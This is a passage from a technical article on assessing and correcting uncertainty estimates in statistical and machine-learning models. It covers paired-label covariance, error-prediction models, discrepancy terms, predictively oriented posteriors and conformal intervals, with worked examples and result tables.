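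The low values are also weak evidence of good spread. Only a tenth of the images are positive in each task, so a model that predicted 0.1 for every image, with no spread, would score 0. The random forest's result may partly come from the binning. Within a bin, the measure averages each tree's predictions over the images, which removes disagreements between trees that vary from image to image. The reported variance still includes those disagreements. The forest's ordinary calibration error was only 0.01 to 0.04, and the squares of errors that size are far below its score.

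### Two independent outcomes for each input

A single label per input can't distinguish a group in which every true probability is 0.5 from one in which half are 0 and half are 1. A second label can. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent outcomes for the same input, their noise terms are unrelated, so the product of their residuals averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-m(x))(y_2-m(x))\big]=\big(f^*(x)-m(x)\big)^2 .$$

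The average product doesn't include the noise variance, so the user doesn't need to know how noisy the outcomes are. For the straight line at $x=1$, the average product is $0.67^2=0.44$, which is the exact squared error.

In a group of inputs with the same calibrated prediction, the average product is the covariance of the two labels. This covariance equals the mean squared difference between the true probabilities and the prediction. The next table gives the covariance for the classifier that cannot use B and for a world in which the labels really are random.

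| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Both labels positive, if B determines the label | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Both labels positive, if labels are random | 0.9801 | 0.25 |
| Covariance, if B determines the label | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Covariance, if labels are random | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's posterior, entropy and calibration were the same in both worlds, but the covariance differs. In group 2, ten pairs are enough to tell the worlds apart, since the probability of all ten matching would be about 0.001 if the labels were random. Group 1 needs about 350 pairs for the same confidence, because random labels would match 98% of the time.

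The covariance is still an average over the group. In group 1, it corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1, but the prediction is off by 0.01 for 99% of the inputs and by 0.99 for the rest. The user learns that the model is missing something, but not which inputs have the large errors.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built this idea into training. Their network learns to predict both labels of a pair, and it sees the first before predicting the second. For an outcome $y$, they estimate the squared error as

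$$p(y\mid x)\,\big[p(y\mid y,x)-p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $p(y\mid y,x)$ is the predicted probability that the second label is $y$ when the first was $y$. In group 2, seeing a positive label raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, so the estimate is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A network that already knew the true probabilities would gain nothing from the first label. The researchers call using it "cheating", hence their title.

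They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The networks predicted the share of people who chose each class, so the researchers could measure the squared error almost directly. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The figures below are sums over the classes, averaged over eight training runs. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, and Epinet combines a trained network with a fixed random one, like the randomised priors described earlier.

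| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
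| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version while its variance stayed the same. Johnson and colleagues also sorted the predictions into 100 bins by reported variance. The ensemble's average gap between variance and error across bins was 0.039, the same as its overall gap, so it must have underestimated the error in practically every bin. The average gap for SNGP trained on pairs was 0.009. All the methods learned from two labels per image, but the others treated the labels as separate examples, so they could not use how the labels were paired.

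The pair-trained networks were not perfectly calibrated. They sometimes overfitted this small dataset and gave negative variances, which the researchers reduced with a penalty.

The same approach works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of $\pi$, such as "That's an even number". The model may give a statement a low probability because it doesn't know the digit or because the digit can be described in many ways. The ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y\mid y,x)$ distinguishes these cases. If the probability of "It is 7" rises from 0.1 to 1 after the model sees that answer once, the ratio is 0.1, which indicates that the model didn't know the digit. If the probability stays at 0.1, the ratio is 1, and the low probability reflects the many possible descriptions. For a model that predicts pairs with perfect calibration, the share of false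 statements it generates is at most one minus the average ratio.

The bound usually held in the experiment, and filtering by the ratio left no more false statements than grouping answers by meaning did. Some malformed statements had ratios of around 10,000, which is impossible under perfect calibration. Training requires pairs of independent answers, which ordinary text collections seldom contain.

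For yes-or-no outcomes, a separate set of paired outcomes, two for each input, can also correct a model trained in the usual way. The user divides each product of residuals by the model's reported variance and averages the results. An average of 4 means the squared error is four times the reported variance. Johnson and colleagues prove that intervals widened by an upper confidence limit on this ratio contain the true probability at a chosen rate, without assumptions about the true function. The rate is an average over inputs. Their demonstration used a million pairs.

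Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to more than two labels. They require the distribution of a model's predictions in each group to match the distribution of the true probabilities there. The average entropy of the predictions then equals the average entropy of the true probabilities, and the mutual-information term equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. Both parts of the usual split therefore have the meaning users want, at least on average within the group.

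Two labels per input determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group. This is enough for measures built from squares but not for entropy. For example, a group whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 in equal shares has an average entropy of 0.50 nats. A group with 18% at 0, 64% at 0.5 and 18% at 1 has the same mean and variance, but its average entropy is 0.44 nats. More labels per input narrow the range of possible average entropies. On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving well beyond two labels per image. The images that the corrected model rated as mostly epistemic showed objects in close-up or from unusual angles, but people could identify them easily. Those it rated as mostly aleatoric were mainly of poor quality, and people disagreed about them.

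The number of examples needed for this correction grows with the number of possible label combinations, which is 100,000 for ten classes and five labels. Often a second label does not exist. A patient, for example, has only one outcome. The labels must also be independent. If the second annotator sees the first one's answer, the labels will match too often, and the model will appear more ignorant than it is.

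### Predicting the error directly

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict the first model's error, instead of using the spread of predictions. It defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, which is a predictor's expected loss at an input minus the lowest possible expected loss there. Excess risk is $(f^*(x)-m(x))^2$ for squared loss and the divergence of the true probabilities from the predicted ones for logarithmic loss, and both include bias. The second model learns the expected loss from the first model's errors on data it did not train on, and the user then subtracts an estimate of the noise. Without a noise estimate, the predicted loss is an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

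For the straight line, the second model would learn an expected squared residual of 0.12 at the centre, 0.01 where the line crosses the parabola, and 0.45 at the ends. Subtracting the true noise variance of 0.01 gives the line's squared errors of 0.11, 0 and 0.44. The result depends heavily on the source of the noise estimate. Subtracting the straight-line learner's own estimate of 0.099 instead gives 0.02, −0.09 and 0.36, and the difference averages zero over the whole interval. The classifier that can't use B has the same problem. Its average entropy equals its expected loss in both groups, so subtracting the entropy from the loss leaves zero.

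The noise variance can be estimated from repeated outcomes for the same input, because it equals half the average squared difference between two such outcomes. Uncertainty estimates are also easier to test when outcomes have no noise, as in many computer simulations.

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the method with a Gaussian process trained on two separate stretches of a function. Its standard deviation was too small in the gap between them. After they added five points to its training data, its estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere. The second model instead learned from the errors the process had made at those points before they were added, using them to relate the process's variance to its actual error. This gave more reasonable uncertainties in the gap.

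Testing on new points before they enter the training set suits active learning and similar settings, because each point serves as held-out data without being withheld from later training. But the recorded errors soon go out of date, since a large error at some input usually shrinks once the first model has trained on that input. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model additional inputs that describe the current state of the first, mainly its variance and an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region. They report that the resulting estimates improved existing methods of searching for a function's maximum and could guide exploration in reinforcement learning.

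The second model has its own inductive bias. If it also receives shrunken images without the mark that shows B, it can learn only the average loss in each group. If it receives the full images, it may learn that some inputs in group 1 have a loss of 4.6, but then an engineer could use the same images to improve the classifier. The second model's predictions are also extrapolations for inputs far from all the held-out data. Rivera's correction for Gaussian processes also depends on nearby held-out errors.

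### Adding a term for the model's error

Scientists who want to keep a physical model often add its error to the statistical model explicitly. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan introduced the standard version in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001). Leaving out a scaling factor, they write each observation as

$$y=f_\theta(x)+\delta(x)+\text{noise},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the physical model and the discrepancy $\delta$ has a Gaussian process prior. If $f_\theta$ is a straight line and the data come from the parabola, $\delta$ can learn the missing curve. The hypothesis class then effectively contains the truth, and within the range of the data both the error and the spread shrink as observations accumulate. Ordinary single outcomes are enough.

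However, the data determine only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. The constant 1/3 with a discrepancy of $x^2-1/3$ fits the parabola exactly as well as the constant 0 with a discrepancy of $x^2$. Only the priors favour one over the other, so more observations may leave the uncertainty about the constant almost unchanged. This matters to a scientist who wants the value of a physical constant, though not for predictions between the observations.

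In *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied a simple machine whose output falls short of the model's prediction because of friction. Without a discrepancy term, their estimate of the machine's efficiency was biased and overconfident. With a Gaussian process discrepancy $\delta$, predictions within the range of the data were correct, but they recovered the efficiency only when the prior included realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. Outside the range of the data, $\delta$ returns to its prior like any Gaussian process, so its spread there is again an assumption.

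### Posteriors fitted for prediction

A learner can also keep a simple hypothesis class and change the rule that turns data into a posterior. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the Bayesian posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameters that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n},$$

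where $\Pi$ is the prior. The first term averages the losses of the individual members, so with unlimited data it is lowest when $Q$ puts everything on the best one. They replace it with the loss of the averaged prediction,

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}.$$

If averaging several members predicts better than any single member, the new posterior keeps all of those members, however much data arrives. For the parabola, it would keep several different lines. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the new posterior converges to the average that predicts best and still concentrates on the true parameter if the model is correct. They compare the remaining spread to physicists' attitude to measurements that contradict their standard theory. More of the same measurements don't make physicists more confident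 in any version of the theory.

The lasting spread indicates misspecification, but it need not equal the distance from the true function. Suppose outcomes come equally often from two Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 1, while the model assumes a single Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean. The Bayesian posterior concentrates at 0, the correct mean of the outcomes. The predictively oriented posterior puts half its weight on −2 and half on 2. It predicts individual outcomes much better, but its variance of 4 does not measure the error in the mean, which is zero.

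Single yes-or-no outcomes cause a different problem. The averaged prediction for a coin depends only on the mean of $\theta$, so every $Q$ with the same mean has the same loss. If half of all tosses are heads and the prior is uniform, the best $Q$ is the prior, with a variance of 0.083, whether there have been ten tosses or a million. The guarantee of concentration can't cover this case, even though the model is correct, because one label per input contains no information about how the probabilities vary around their mean. Paired labels are necessary for the same reason.

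These posteriors are also harder to compute. Even for simple models they have no explicit density, and adding a new observation takes more than updating the old posterior. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie and Sharrock, 2026) reports that existing sampling methods trade accuracy against computation, and derives an approximation whose density can be computed at any parameter value.

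### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction corrects intervals without requiring the user to know why they are wrong. In its simplest form, the user sets aside calibration data, calculates how far each outcome lies from the model's prediction, and uses a high quantile of these distances as the half-width of new intervals. With 99 calibration points and a target of 95%, the half-width is the 95th smallest distance. If a new point comes from the same source as the calibration points, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the half-width only 5% of the time. This result requires no assumptions about the model or the true function.

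*Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to surrogate models, for which each data point may take hours of simulation. The method refits the Gaussian process once without each observation and records the error at that point, so no data has to be set aside. It divides each error by the posterior standard deviation, which makes the intervals wider where the standard deviation is larger. If the standard deviation is ten times too small everywhere, the quantile of the scaled errors is ten times larger, so the intervals don't change. The simulations in the paper have no output noise, so the intervals cover the true function. With noisy outcomes, they cover noise and model error together, without separating the two.

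This leave-one-out approach is known to guarantee only 90% coverage for intervals with a nominal level of 95%, though a more cautious version guarantees the full 95%. In tests on several datasets, Jaber and colleagues found a significant correlation between interval width and absolute error. They also applied the method to a simulation of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors.

All these guarantees hold on average over inputs. The next table shows results for conformal intervals around the straight line, given plenty of calibration data. The first column of results uses the same width everywhere, and the second scales the width by the line's posterior standard deviation, as Jaber and colleagues do for Gaussian processes.

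| | Constant width | Scaled by posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width at $x=0$ | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Half-width at $x=1$ | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Coverage over the whole interval | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage within 0.1 of the centre | 99% | 76% |
| Coverage more than 0.9 from the centre | 55% | 97% |

After scaling, the intervals have the right coverage at the ends but fail at the centre, where the posterior variance is smallest and the line is still off by 0.33. Scaling corrects the overall level of uncertainty, but the original model still determines how that uncertainty varies across inputs. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that this limitation is unavoidable in general. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at every input for any distribution needs intervals of infinite expected length.

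The guarantee also does not extend beyond the range of the calibration data. At $x=6$, the constant-width interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.92, but the outcome is close to 36.

The choice between these tests and corrections depends mostly on which data a user can collect.

| Method | Data needed | What it recovers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned held-out errors | Held-out outcomes and the noise level | Average error at each level of spread | Errors that differ within a bin |
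| Epistemic calibration | Many held-out labels | Errors in the mean prediction for each group | Wrong size of spread; errors that cancel within a group |
| Paired outcomes | Two or more independent outcomes per input | Mean squared distance from the truth in each group | Outcomes that occur only once; finding the exceptions in a group |
| Error prediction | Held-out errors and an independent noise estimate | Error at individual inputs, including bias | Noise estimates that contain bias; regions without held-out data |
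| Discrepancy term | Single outcomes and a prior for the discrepancy | Missing structure within the range of the data | Physical parameters; extrapolation |
| Predictively oriented posterior | Single outcomes | Lasting spread when no single member fits | Spread that differs from the error in the mean; yes-or-no outcomes |
| Conformal intervals | Calibration data from the same source as new inputs | Correct average coverage | Coverage at individual inputs; shifted data |
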